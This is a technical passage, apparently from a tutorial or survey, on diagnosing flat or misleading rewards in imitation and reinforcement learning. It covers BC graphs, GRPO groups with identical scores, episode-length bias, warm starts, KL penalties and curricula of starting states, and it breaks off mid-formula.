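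A reward can vary a lot and still point the wrong way. To check its direction, collect behaviours that range from random to the demonstrator's own and see whether the reward rises along this ladder. Freund and colleagues built such a test, the BC graph (BC stands for behavioural cloning), in three steps:

1. Train a clone on plenty of demonstrations. Every few updates, let it run and save the trajectory. This gives N trajectories of mostly increasing quality.
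2. Train the reward on these trajectories in order, as if they came from a reinforcement-learning run, with one demonstration as the expert data. Save a version of the reward at each stage, N in all.
3. Score trajectory 1 with version 1, trajectory 2 with version 2, and so on, and plot each score against the trajectory's true task reward.

Each version of the learner must be paired with the reward from the same stage of training, because this kind of reward changes as the learner changes, and the learner only ever receives scores from the current version.

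If the graph does not rise, some poor behaviour scores at least as well as better ones, and a learner that maximises the reward may get stuck on that behaviour. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the paper's method of training two density models jointly gave a rising graph, while training the same models separately gave a poor one. The rising graph dipped at the end, where the clone earned more task reward than the demonstrator. Freund and colleagues regard the dip as correct because the clone no longer behaved like the demonstrator.

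A rising graph doesn't guarantee that the learner will succeed. An ordinary neural network used in place of the density models also produced a good graph on HalfCheetah, but the learner trained with that network scored 0.00 on a scale where the expert scores 1. One likely reason is that the ladder contains only clones, and a learner that explores by trial and error will try behaviours no clone produced. The graph can also rise overall but be flat on the lowest rungs, where an untrained learner starts.

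A rising graph may not be necessary for learning. The separately trained density models reached 0.64 on HalfCheetah despite their poor graph, although they never got above 0.14 on the other four robots. Freund and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can overcome some lack of an upward trend. A poor graph is a good reason to fix the reward before starting a full run, but it doesn't prove that the run would fail.

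### Track the discriminator and the overlap

If the reward comes from a discriminator, one check is to measure its accuracy during training on held-out demonstrations and fresh learner samples. Accuracy close to 100 per cent is a warning, because a near-perfect discriminator can give all the learner's attempts almost the same reward.

Accuracy stops being informative quite early, though. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, an ideal discriminator is right 97.7 per cent of the time when the means are 4 apart and more than 99.9999 per cent of the time when they are 10 apart. Over the same range, the log density ratio at the learner's mean falls from −8 to −50, so the average log ratio and the reward standard deviation are worth recording too. Accuracy near 50 per cent is ambiguous, since either the learner matches the demonstrator or the discriminator has learned nothing.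 Testing the discriminator on random behaviour from the bottom of the ladder shows which is true, because a working discriminator should recognise that behaviour easily.

The share of the learner's pairs that fall inside the demonstrations' support is a useful check with any type of reward. A pair counts as inside if it is close enough to the demonstrations, measured for example by its distance to the nearest demonstrated pair, with the threshold set so that 95 per cent of held-out demonstrated pairs meet it. If the share stays near zero while the reward climbs, the learner is probably earning reward for something other than imitation.

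These measurements need to continue throughout training. In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) show a simulated humanoid that learned a walking style from a discriminator, then got visibly worse after about 16 million samples. They attribute changes in performance like this partly to the discriminator's boundary, which shifts whenever the learner's behavior changes.

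### Groups with identical scores

Many language models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. The weight on answer i, its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in 16 is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. If all 16 receive the same reward, the formula gives 0/0, which implementations set to zero, and the prompt contributes no reward-driven update. At a success rate of 1 per cent, this happens to about 85 per cent of groups of 16, 53 per cent of groups of 64 and 8 per cent of groups of 256.

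The model may still change on such prompts if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a small model's 512 answers were either all right or all wrong. The penalty dominated the updates on these problems and mainly kept the model close to the reference model.

Graded rewards, which include most demonstration rewards, rarely tie exactly, but they create a different problem. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales every group to the same size, so 16 rewards that differ only in the ninth decimal place produce advantages as large as those of a group with real differences, unless the program adds a small constant to the denominator. A nearly flat reward then produces full-sized updates in more or less arbitrary directions. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Critic Or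 Not To Critic* that the division can give uninformative groups too much weight, especially with continuous rewards. In their main robot-control comparisons, they subtract the mean without dividing. The number to monitor is therefore the standard deviation of the rewards before any rescaling.

### How training recipes handle these groups

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the fraction of prompts whose answers have non-zero reward variance. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the fraction of tasks with at least one correct answer. All-correct and all-wrong groups of answers are best counted separately, because only the all-wrong ones are a problem. In *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe, the share of all-correct prompts kept rising during training, so a drop in groups with non-zero reward variance can also be a sign of progress.

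The usual response is to discard uniform groups and generate replacements. DAPO samples 16 answers per prompt and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. Adding this step, the last of five changes to the recipe, raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes a version that refills the batch continuously. For the smaller reasoning model, the team also sampled eight answers per prompt before training and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5 per cent.

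Training recipes differ on whether a discarded prompt can return. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) permanently removes prompts once their pass rate reaches 90 per cent. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts where at least half the answers are wrong but some are right, and a prompt that is too hard now can come back later. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), SRPO also keeps prompts whose answers are all wrong so that they can be used later.

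Filtering doesn't always help. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 70.6 per cent with filtering and 71.2 per cent without. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that filtering alone did worse than adapting the number of attempts to each prompt. Filtering also uses a lot of compute, because the model must write answers before they can be discarded. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids some of this computation by predicting each prompt's difficulty first. Instead of discarding uniform groups, *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) used larger ones, which cut the rate of uniform groups by 17 per cent. After this and other changes, about 5 per cent of groups were still uniform.

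Filtering cannot show a model how to solve a prompt on which every answer failed. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a training method that uses groups of 16 answers must generate about seven groups for each one it keeps. At 0.1 per cent it must generate about 63, and at zero it never fills the batch. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforce-Ada* that a model never learns hard prompts if training always discards them.

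They also show that many groups of attempts are all wrong only because the groups are too small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 26.5 per cent of a set of mathematics problems correctly on one attempt, but solved 81.3 per cent at least once in 256 attempts. Their method therefore gives hard prompts more attempts. Nearly a fifth of the problems still had no correct answer after 256 attempts, and these need information from outside the learner's own answers. *EmoGavel* (2026), for example, adds the correct answer to all-wrong groups, and Liu and colleagues break hard problems into sub-questions that earn partial credit.

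### Rewards that depend on episode length

Discriminator rewards that are always positive favour long episodes, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls survival bias. Rewards that are always negative favour short episodes, which the paper calls termination bias.

In an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With the reward −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, so the learner earns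 more by taking the detour than by copying the demonstrator.

As a control, they also fixed D at 0.5 everywhere, so that every step earned the same positive reward and the demonstrations played no role. A simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it earned more reward by staying upright longer. Anyone who suspects this bias can repeat the test by replacing the reward with a constant of the same sign. If the learner behaves much the same, its progress came from episode length.

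The 2020 paper argues that rewards that can be positive or negative, such as the log density ratio, avoid both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues object that the log ratio is mostly negative early in training, so the learner still tends to end its episodes early. This matters most when the learner starts far from the demonstrations. The cause is that programs implicitly give zero reward for all the time after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore add an "ended" state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, so that ending is worth more when the demonstrator also ends there.

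### Telling the failures apart

Some training algorithms use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from the current state. If the critic is wrong, learning can stall even though the demonstration reward is informative. Wei and colleagues approximate how well an update lines up with the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of attempts in the batch, ν is the noise level and c is the alignment of the average update. A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the alignment above c, and relying on an inaccurate critic lowers c. A stall that persists with much larger batches therefore points to the critic, provided the rewards vary and the ladder rises. A small critic error is no reassurance by itself, because a flat reward is very easy to predict.

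| Condition | Rewards over the learner's attempts | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished signal | Low mean, almost no spread | Held-out demonstrations score far higher, and few of the learner's samples lie inside their support |
| Convergence | High mean, little spread | The learner scores about the same as held-out demonstrations, and a working discriminator is right only about half the time |
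| Varied but misleading reward | Clear spread, often a rising mean | Task success does not rise with the reward, or a poor behaviour on the ladder outscores a better one |
| Episode-length bias | Totals vary mainly with length | Episodes keep getting longer or shorter, and a constant reward of the same sign has a similar effect |
| Critic that has not learned | Clear spread, but the mean stalls | The critic's predictions do not follow actual returns, and learning improves without the critic |

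## Starting from a model already trained on demonstrations

When the learner is so far from the demonstrations that all its attempts earn the same reward, one remedy is to bring it closer without changing the reward. A warm start does this with supervised training on the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning begins once some of the learner's own attempts earn more than others.

### Why supervised training still makes progress

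The supervised loss averages over the demonstrator's behaviour, so its gradient doesn't vanish even if the learner would almost never produce that behaviour. Razin and colleagues calculated how much time this saves in a simplified setting, a linear classifier with a softmax output. The inputs are at right angles, so learning about one doesn't affect the others, and the learning rate is so small that training is effectively continuous. The right label earns a reward of 1 and every wrong label earns −1.

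Suppose the model starts out wrong on one training example, with its probability spread evenly over the wrong labels, and let SD be the initial standard deviation of the reward on that example. The right label takes time at least of order 1/SD² to become the most probable under reinforcement learning, and at most of order ln(1/SD) under supervised training. At SD = 0.002, where the right label starts with a probability of one in a million, these are 250,000 and about 6, ignoring constants. With two labels and a single training example, solving the paper's equations exactly gives times of about 250,007 and 7.4. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

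The difference arises at the start, because the reinforcement-learning gradient shrinks with the right label's probability and the supervised gradient does not. In this example, reinforcement learning starts half a million times slower and spends almost all its time near the starting point. Halving the initial probability would double the time for reinforcement learning but add only about 0.35 to the time for supervised training.

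### Experiments on seven text tasks

Razin and colleagues' main experiments, from 2023, used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small language models by current standards. The seven tasks included answering questions about stories, describing tables, translating and summarising. The reward measured overlap with a human-written reference text on six of the tasks and came from a sentiment classifier on the seventh.

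The clearest failure was on NarrativeQA, the story questions. The untrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question, so nearly all its outputs scored about equally badly. Its mean reward on the training questions was 0.110. Reinforcement learning alone left it at 0.101, whereas supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. On the table descriptions, adding supervised training first raised the final reward from 0.095 to 0.342.

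Much of that improvement came directly from the supervised phase, which alone reached 0.493 on NarrativeQA. A warm start isn't always necessary. On a dialogue task where the initial rewards varied more, reinforcement learning from the untrained model reached 0.224, compared with 0.189 for supervised training alone.

On NarrativeQA, the researchers also tried three remedies that take less compute, with three settings for each. All of them did worse than the default on the training questions.

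| Change to reinforcement learning | Settings tried | Best mean reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 1.5, 2 and 2.5 (default 1) | 0.077 |
| Bonus for entropy, or randomness | 0.01, 0.1 and 1 (default 0) | 0.080 |
| Warm start | | 0.537 |

Like Adam's rescaling, a higher learning rate fails because it enlarges the update for every prompt alike. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus makes the model's choices more random, but there are so many possible texts that the extra randomness mostly replaces one bad answer with another.

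Poor exploration can't fully explain these failures, because reinforcement learning with exact gradients also stalled on the small classification tasks from the previous section. In each task, a network first learned to spread its probability over several labels per example, most of them random, and then had to learn a single label. For a tenth of the examples, the new label was not among the earlier ones, so nearly all the network's guesses earned the same low reward.

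Reinforcement learning still had not reached a high reward on those examples after 5,000 passes through the data, though it did on the others. Raising the reward for wrong labels from −1 to 0.5 made the average reward fairly high from the start but did not change the result.

### How much supervised training to do

A warm start can be short. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase, even when that phase was cut to 1 per cent of the labelled inputs and 40 per cent of the usual number of steps. The model had a noticeably lower reward after the short phase than after the full one, and reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap. Because so little of the final result came directly from the demonstrations, this is better evidence that the warm start made reinforcement learning itself work than the 0.537 is.

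The supervised phase only has to make good answers common enough to sample. If it raises the success rate on a prompt from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one success rises from under 2 per cent to 56 per cent. Reinforcement learning can then learn from those successes, even though the model still fails 19 times out of 20.

Too much supervised training can also cause problems, because many passes over a small set of demonstrations can make a model nearly deterministic. If it gives the same answer to a prompt 999 times in 1,000, then 98 per cent of groups of 16 contain only that answer. This is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the learning signal disappears again because the model no longer produces different answers. It therefore makes sense to choose the saved version of the supervised model with the fewest prompts where the mean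 reward is low and the rewards barely vary, which may not be the version with the best supervised loss.

Razin and colleagues did not test large models or rewards learned from human preferences, so their 1 per cent figure may not apply to either. More capable language models should have fewer prompts on which every answer fails, but the 2025 experiments by Xiong and colleagues showed that they still have some.

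### A large case: Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe a much longer task, which was to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft within ten minutes, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The program earned rewards for collecting or making each item on the way to the pickaxe, not for matching demonstrations, but a program starting from scratch would have the same problem of getting almost no learning signal. Collecting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a policy that attacks at random half the time does this about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

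Videos of people playing were plentiful but did not show which keys the players pressed. The team therefore paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their actions. It trained a model on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then used that model to label 70,000 hours of online video. The team trained the starting model by behaviour cloning on the labelled video.

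Reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. It learned every step up to mining iron ore and building furnaces when it started from the clone, but it didn't learn to smelt the iron, probably because the clone almost never did so by chance. The best run added a second round of cloning on videos of the first few minutes of a game. After reinforcement learning, that model made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games, collected diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. The corresponding figures for human players with the same goal were 57, 15 and 12 per cent.

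The team could choose between two datasets for the second round of cloning. Further cloning on recordings of paid players building a house made the model produce 213 times as many crafting tables as before, and it began to make stone tools. Further cloning on the early-game videos produced only 2.5 times as many crafting tables and no new skills. Yet in preliminary runs, reinforcement learning worked better when it started from the early-game model. One possible explanation is that ten minutes of house-building is a narrow activity, and training on it weakened skills the model needed later. The result suggests running a short trial of reinforcement learning from each model before choosing one.

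### Penalising distance from the reference model

The successful Minecraft runs also penalized the KL divergence between the learner and the original clone. Without this penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 of the 1.3 million games, and the learner collected only early items such as logs, planks and sticks. Baker and colleagues think that the learner forgot skills before they could bring any reward. While it was learning to chop trees, it got no reward for making a wooden pickaxe, so the reward did not preserve that skill.

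The penalty also limits what the learner can become. Suppose the learner makes a single choice, and training maximises the expected reward minus α times KL(π‖π₀), where π is the learner and π₀ is the reference model. The best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/α )

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and α is 0.1. The exponential multiplies the weight of the correct answer by about 22,000. If the reference model gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, the best policy gives it more than 99 per cent of the time. If the reference model gives it one time in a million, the best policy gives it only about 2 per cent of the time, however long training lasts. Lowering α to 0.05 would raise that figure above 99 per cent, but the learner would still have to find the answer first. A penalty therefore suits a warm start that already produces the wanted behaviour occasionally,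 but it can keep a learner with a poor warm start close to the wrong behaviour.

There is another difficulty, which concerns states the demonstrations don't cover. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots whose policies draw each action from a normal distribution. A neural network sets the mean and standard deviation of this distribution in every state. If the learner's standard deviation is σ, the reference's is σ₀ and their means are d apart, the divergence is

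KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + d²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

Supervised training does not constrain σ₀ in states unlike the demonstrated ones, and Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ collapsed towards zero there. The reference model was therefore most confident in the states least like its training data, where it should have been uncertain, with a large σ₀ and a weak penalty.

The penalty rises steeply as σ₀ shrinks because σ₀² is in the denominator. With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the divergence is 1.6 at σ₀ = 0.5, 12.5 at σ₀ = 0.1 and about 1,300 at σ₀ = 0.01. The gradient grows in the same way, so the penalty outweighs the reward and pulls the learner towards actions that are little better than guesses.

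To check that the variance was responsible, the researchers kept a reference model's average actions fixed and changed only its variance. The average actions were good enough to achieve 60 per cent of the best return. Smaller variances gave larger penalties, larger gradients and lower returns. The researchers then replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new state with the demonstrated ones and is less certain when the state resembles them less.

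On a simulated task in which a robot hand opens a door, every reference model had the same average actions, which succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, and the models differed only in how they estimated their uncertainty. With the Gaussian process, the learner's success rate reached nearly 100 per cent. With neural-network estimates, including ones that combined several networks, it never got above about 20 per cent and later declined. Those networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum for σ₀ is not enough. The minimum stops the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still keeps the learner close to the reference model's actions where those actions are bad.

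The fault is not always this damaging. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, two neural-network methods of estimating uncertainty were competitive with the Gaussian process when given 15 demonstrations. With only one demonstration, the Gaussian process did as well as it had with 15 and clearly outperformed the other two. But it is slower, and with 15,000 demonstrated state-action pairs, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

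Language models have a milder version of the problem because they choose from a finite list of tokens. If the learner always picks a token that the reference gives a one-in-a-million probability, the penalty at that position is about 14, and it grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. But if the reference gives high probability to the wrong tokens on unfamiliar text, the penalty still pushes the learner toward them.

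### How practice can undo a warm start

A learner that starts as a clone of the demonstrator often gets worse almost at once when it begins training on a discriminator's reward. A new discriminator has random weights, so its first rewards are arbitrary. If leaning backwards happens to score slightly higher, a robot that already walks may start to lean and fall over a few updates later. By the time the discriminator has learned to recognise the demonstrations, the learner has moved away from them and may be back where the reward is flat.

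*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) tested IQ-Learn and PPIL, two methods that learn the reward and the policy together, starting each from a policy cloned from the demonstrations. Both methods quickly unlearned the cloned policy, so any head start was small or temporary.

Training the discriminator first, with the policy frozen, would remove the arbitrary early rewards. But after enough training, the discriminator would be nearly perfect and its rewards would be flat again.

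The critic can also cause unlearning, even if the reward is correct. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of improving a robot policy that already worked fairly well. The rival methods used a reliable reward of −1 per step until the robot succeeded, but most of them lost much of the robot's skill early in training on at least some tasks. The researchers attribute this to the policy following a new critic whose first predictions are poor. On the Hammer Cleanup task, one method took about 300,000 steps to return to its starting performance.

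### Deriving the reward from the clone

Watson and colleagues' solution is to calculate the reward from the cloned policy, so that the clone is already the best policy for that reward when practice starts. Their derivation begins with reinforcement learning that penalises the KL divergence from a fixed policy p, here one that chooses all actions with equal probability. The best policy for that problem is

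π(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s, both with the penalty included. Usually one knows the reward, estimates Q and V, and calculates the policy. Watson and colleagues go the other way. Taking logarithms and using the fact that Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′ gives

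α log( π(a|s)/p(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + γ E(V(s′)) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a correction that depends only on the states before and after the action. This correction doesn't change which policy is best. The left-hand side contains only π and p, so if we replace π with the clone, it becomes a reward we can calculate without a discriminator or samples from the learner.

Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and α is 1. In a demonstrated state, the clone's actions follow a normal distribution around the right action with a standard deviation of 0.1. The right action earns a reward of about 2.1, and an action 0.3 away from it earns about −2.4. In an unfamiliar state, the clone should choose all actions with equal probability, so every action earns 0. The learner therefore does best by staying in demonstrated states and acting correctly there, and it gains by returning to them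 if it leaves.

This works only if the clone really does become uncertain in unfamiliar states, which, as Rudner and colleagues showed, ordinary networks don't. Watson and colleagues use a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions, which makes its predictions return to the uniform distribution away from the data. The full method has four steps:

1. Train the clone on the demonstrations, using this kind of network.
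2. Calculate the reward from the clone.
3. Train the critic on the demonstrations with this reward, so that its predictions are sensible before practice starts.
4. Let the clone practise, with a weaker penalty than the α in the formula, measured from the clone itself. When the researchers measured it from the uniform policy instead, the learner diverged.

A cloned policy can improve by training on a reward for which it is already the best policy, because cloning taught it only what to do in demonstrated states. Practice shows which actions in other states lead back to the demonstrated ones, and the policy learns those actions through the critic. In one small simulated world, a clone matched the demonstrator in calm conditions but scored only 0.002 when the researchers added random wind. With the wind, the demonstrator scored 0.052 and the new method, which had trained without wind, scored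 0.044.

The reward is flat by design in every unfamiliar state, so it would not help a learner that started far from the demonstrations. The method therefore depends on the warm start. Watson and colleagues met this limit when they replaced practice with a fixed set of other recordings. With few demonstrations, no method they tried solved the tasks. They attribute this to a lack of overlap between the demonstrations and the other recordings, which left the learner with very few informative rewards.

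With practice, the results were much better. On simulated walking and running robots, the method roughly matched the best competing method. On tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, it did as well as cloning or better, while methods that train a reward against the policy struggled. The researchers can't yet predict when a clone will be good enough. Some clones trained on a single demonstration were useless as policies but still gave a reward that led to success. On a harder task, fitting a nut onto a peg from camera images, the clone failed despite plentiful demonstrations, and it still failed after practice.

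### The same method on a larger robot model

Scherer and colleagues improved this method and applied it to pi-0.5, a robot-control model with billions of parameters. Reinforcement learning on the whole model would have taken too much compute, so they fine-tuned it on demonstrations and froze it. They then trained a much smaller policy to imitate the same demonstrations, and the robot executed the average of the two models' actions. Reinforcement learning updated only the small policy. A more common design, in which the small policy learns a correction to the large model's actions, gave a less useful reward, probably because the corrections reflected the large model's errors more than the demonstrator's behaviour.

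On six simulated tasks, only their method never fell below its starting performance. It reached at least 90 per cent success on five. The largest gain was on Threading, a precise insertion task, where success rose from 14 to 92 per cent. It made little progress on Nut Assembly, a long task with several stages, and a rival method, ResFit, did better on one of the other tasks. Besides the reward, the learner received a signal from the simulator when it had completed the task.

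The researchers also tested whether more demonstrations would work as well as practice. Ten times as many demonstrations helped on most of the tasks but not on Threading, and they beat practice only on Nut Assembly. When a real robot had to push a cube along a track, its success rate was nearly perfect after about 28 minutes of practice, but only about 50 per cent with the same amount of additional demonstration data. The robot mainly struggled to recover from small errors, which are rare in demonstrations but constant during practice.

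These gains still depend on the demonstrations used to train the clone. Scherer and colleagues warn that if there are few, the clone will be weak and practice will take longer. Since the reward comes from the clone, practice also reinforces the demonstrator's bad habits, such as hesitating before a movement.

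## Curricula: starting the learner near the demonstrations

A warm start changes what the learner can do before practice begins. A curriculum of starting points leaves the learner as it is and changes where it practises. If an attempt begins in a situation taken from the demonstrations, even an untrained learner starts where the reward is high, and it can find out which actions keep it there. (A curriculum can also change the reward, for example by gradually removing noise from it.)

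### A corridor with 20 steps

Suppose a corridor has 20 steps, with two doors at each. The correct door leads to the next step, and the wrong one ends the attempt. The only reward is 1 for getting through the last correct door. A learner that starts at the first step and picks doors at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If it starts with only three steps left, it succeeds one time in eight.

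A curriculum can start the learner three steps before the end of the demonstrator's recording and move the starting point back three steps whenever the learner's success rate reaches 90 per cent. After each move, the learner has to guess only the new doors, because it has already learned the later ones.

| Stage | Steps from the end | Random behaviour succeeds | The learner succeeds when the stage begins |
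|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 4 | 12 | 0.02% | 11% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.003% | 11% |
| 6 | 18 | 0.0004% | 11% |
| 7 | 20 | 0.0001% | 22.5% |

The average waits for a first success in the seven stages add up to about 57 attempts, compared with about a million without the curriculum. The real total is higher, because reaching 90 per cent takes more than one success per stage. But every stage is about equally hard, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the corridor, whereas without the curriculum each extra step doubles the wait.

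If the starting point moved back ten steps at a time, there would be only two stages, but the first success in each would take about a thousand attempts.

### Starting at random points in a demonstration

A simpler method is to start every attempt at a random point in the recording. In the corridor, random behaviour would then succeed about 5 per cent of the time, mostly on attempts that start in the last few steps.

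*DeepMimic* (2018) uses random starts to train simulated characters to copy short motion-capture clips. Its reward is a weighted sum of four exponentials, which compare the character's joint angles, joint speeds, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass with the clip at the same moment. Like the exponential reward in Random Expert Distillation, these terms flatten quickly as the error grows. The term for hand and foot positions is 0.20 when both hands and both feet are 10 centimetres out of place, and 0.0000006 when they are 30 centimetres out. A character that starts in a pose from the clip begins with nearly the full reward.

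The paper's main example is a backflip. If the character starts every attempt standing, it has to learn the jump first. But a jump followed by a bad landing earns less than no jump, so the reward discourages jumping. With random starts, some attempts begin in mid-air or just before the landing. The character can then learn early in training how to land, which makes the jump worth trying.

The researchers also ended an attempt as soon as the character's torso or head touched the ground. Otherwise, most of the early training data would have shown it struggling on the floor. They tested both changes, scoring the trained characters from a fixed starting pose on a scale from 0 to 1:

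| Skill | Random starts and early ending | Early ending only | Random starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Random starts made a modest difference to the two flips and none to walking or the spin kick, though most of these results come from a single training run. The paper nevertheless describes random starts as vital for skills with a long flight phase, such as the backflip. Ending episodes early made a much bigger difference to the scores of all three acrobatic skills.

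### Working backward

*Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) used an ordered schedule like the one in the corridor. Each attempt starts at a random point within a window of a demonstration. The window is first placed near the end and moves back at fixed times until all attempts start at the beginning. The method needs only the demonstrator's states, not its actions, and the learner trains on the task's own reward, so it can do better than the demonstrator.

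They analysed a simplified problem in which the learner is M steps from a goal, each action takes it one step closer with probability α, and a state's value depends only on its distance from the goal. Ordinary practice then needs a number of attempts that grows at least as fast as (1/α)^(M/2). If the window of starting states moves back m steps at a time, the number grows as (M²/m)(1/α)^m. The exponent is now m, which the researcher can choose. Starting at random points along the whole demonstration also avoids exponential growth in M, but it is slower than the ordered schedule by a factor of about M.

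The experiments fit this analysis fairly well. They used 100 mazes, with demonstrations that followed the shortest path. A learner that always started at the beginning learned nothing useful. With random starts, it came within five steps of the shortest path on 91 per cent of the mazes, and with the ordered schedule it did so on all of them. Ordering the starts made learning faster but wasn't essential.

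The ordered schedule was essential in Pommerman, a game in which four players lay bombs and the last survivor wins. A game can last 800 steps, so few random starts fall close to the end. When the only reward was for winning or losing, the learner learned almost nothing from random starts. With the same reward, the ordered schedule produced a player that regularly beat three copies of the program that had supplied the demonstrations. On ten maps it had not trained on, this player won 416 of 1,000 games, whereas four equal players would win at most 250 each.

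The schedule can also slow learning. If the demonstrator takes a long detour and there is a shortcut near the normal starting point, a learner that starts from that point may find the shortcut by chance, whereas one that follows the schedule spends most of its early training on the detour. A single demonstration also helps little if the task starts in many places, because most of them may be far from anything in the recording.

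A reverse curriculum doesn't always need a demonstration. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, began with a single example of the finished task, such as a key already turned in its lock. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Start from states that are currently useful for training, take 50 random actions at a time, and collect the states this leads to.
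2. Choose 200 of these new states and 100 useful states from earlier rounds.
3. Train the learner from all 300.
4. Keep the states from which it succeeded between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and begin again from those.

The range in the last step keeps the rewards varied. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the reward standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is at least 0.3 throughout the range. It approaches zero for starts that are still too hard and for starts the learner has mastered.

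In simulation, ordinary training with starts spread over the whole area succeeded about 10 per cent of the time at putting a ring on a peg and about 2 per cent at turning a key in a lock. Those successes came from starts where the ring was already on the peg or the key was very close to its final position. With the reverse curriculum, the robot also learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts.

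The method assumes that random actions can lead from the finished task back to the normal starting states. That assumption is reasonable for a key and a lock but not for a robot that handles breakable objects. Random actions may also lead to irrelevant states. In Resnick and colleagues' mazes, this method came within five steps of the shortest path on 51 to 77 per cent of mazes, compared with 94 to 100 per cent for the schedule based on demonstrations.

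### Letting another policy play the first steps

These methods place the learner directly in a chosen state, which is usually possible only in a simulator. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) instead have another policy act first. This guide policy can be a clone of the demonstrator, a hand-written program or anything else that does better than random. It takes the first h steps of each attempt, and the learner takes the rest. At first, h is close to the length of the task. Each time the two together reach a target score, h is reduced, until the learner completes the whole attempt alone.

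Unlike a warm start, this keeps the guide fixed, so an untrained critic can't ruin it.

Uchendu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that received a reward only when it lifted an object. A clone trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded 19 per cent of the time, and a learner guided by that clone reached 91 per cent. When the robot had to pick up a particular object, the success rates were 5 and 54 per cent. With 20,000 demonstrations, a clone alone reached 92 per cent on the first task, so the curriculum had little room to improve the result.

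Choosing h at random for each attempt gave almost the same final results on these tasks, though learning was slower at first. As in Resnick and colleagues' experiments, the order seems to matter more on long tasks. In a large simulated maze with a reduced dataset, the learner scored 36 with the ordered schedule, 18 with h chosen at random and 3 without a guide.

A guide doesn't always help. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, adding a guide to the best competing algorithm reduced its score from 50 to 29 with the full dataset. Uchendu and colleagues also warn that a very bad guide can be worse than none. For example, if the guide stands still in a small maze, the learner gets little time to act until the curriculum is nearly over.

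### The distribution mismatch coefficient

A standard way to measure how good a set of starting points is compares them with the states that the best policy visits. Let μ(s) be the probability that practice starts in state s, and d*(s) the share of its time that the best policy spends there when it does the real task, with later steps discounted. The distribution mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

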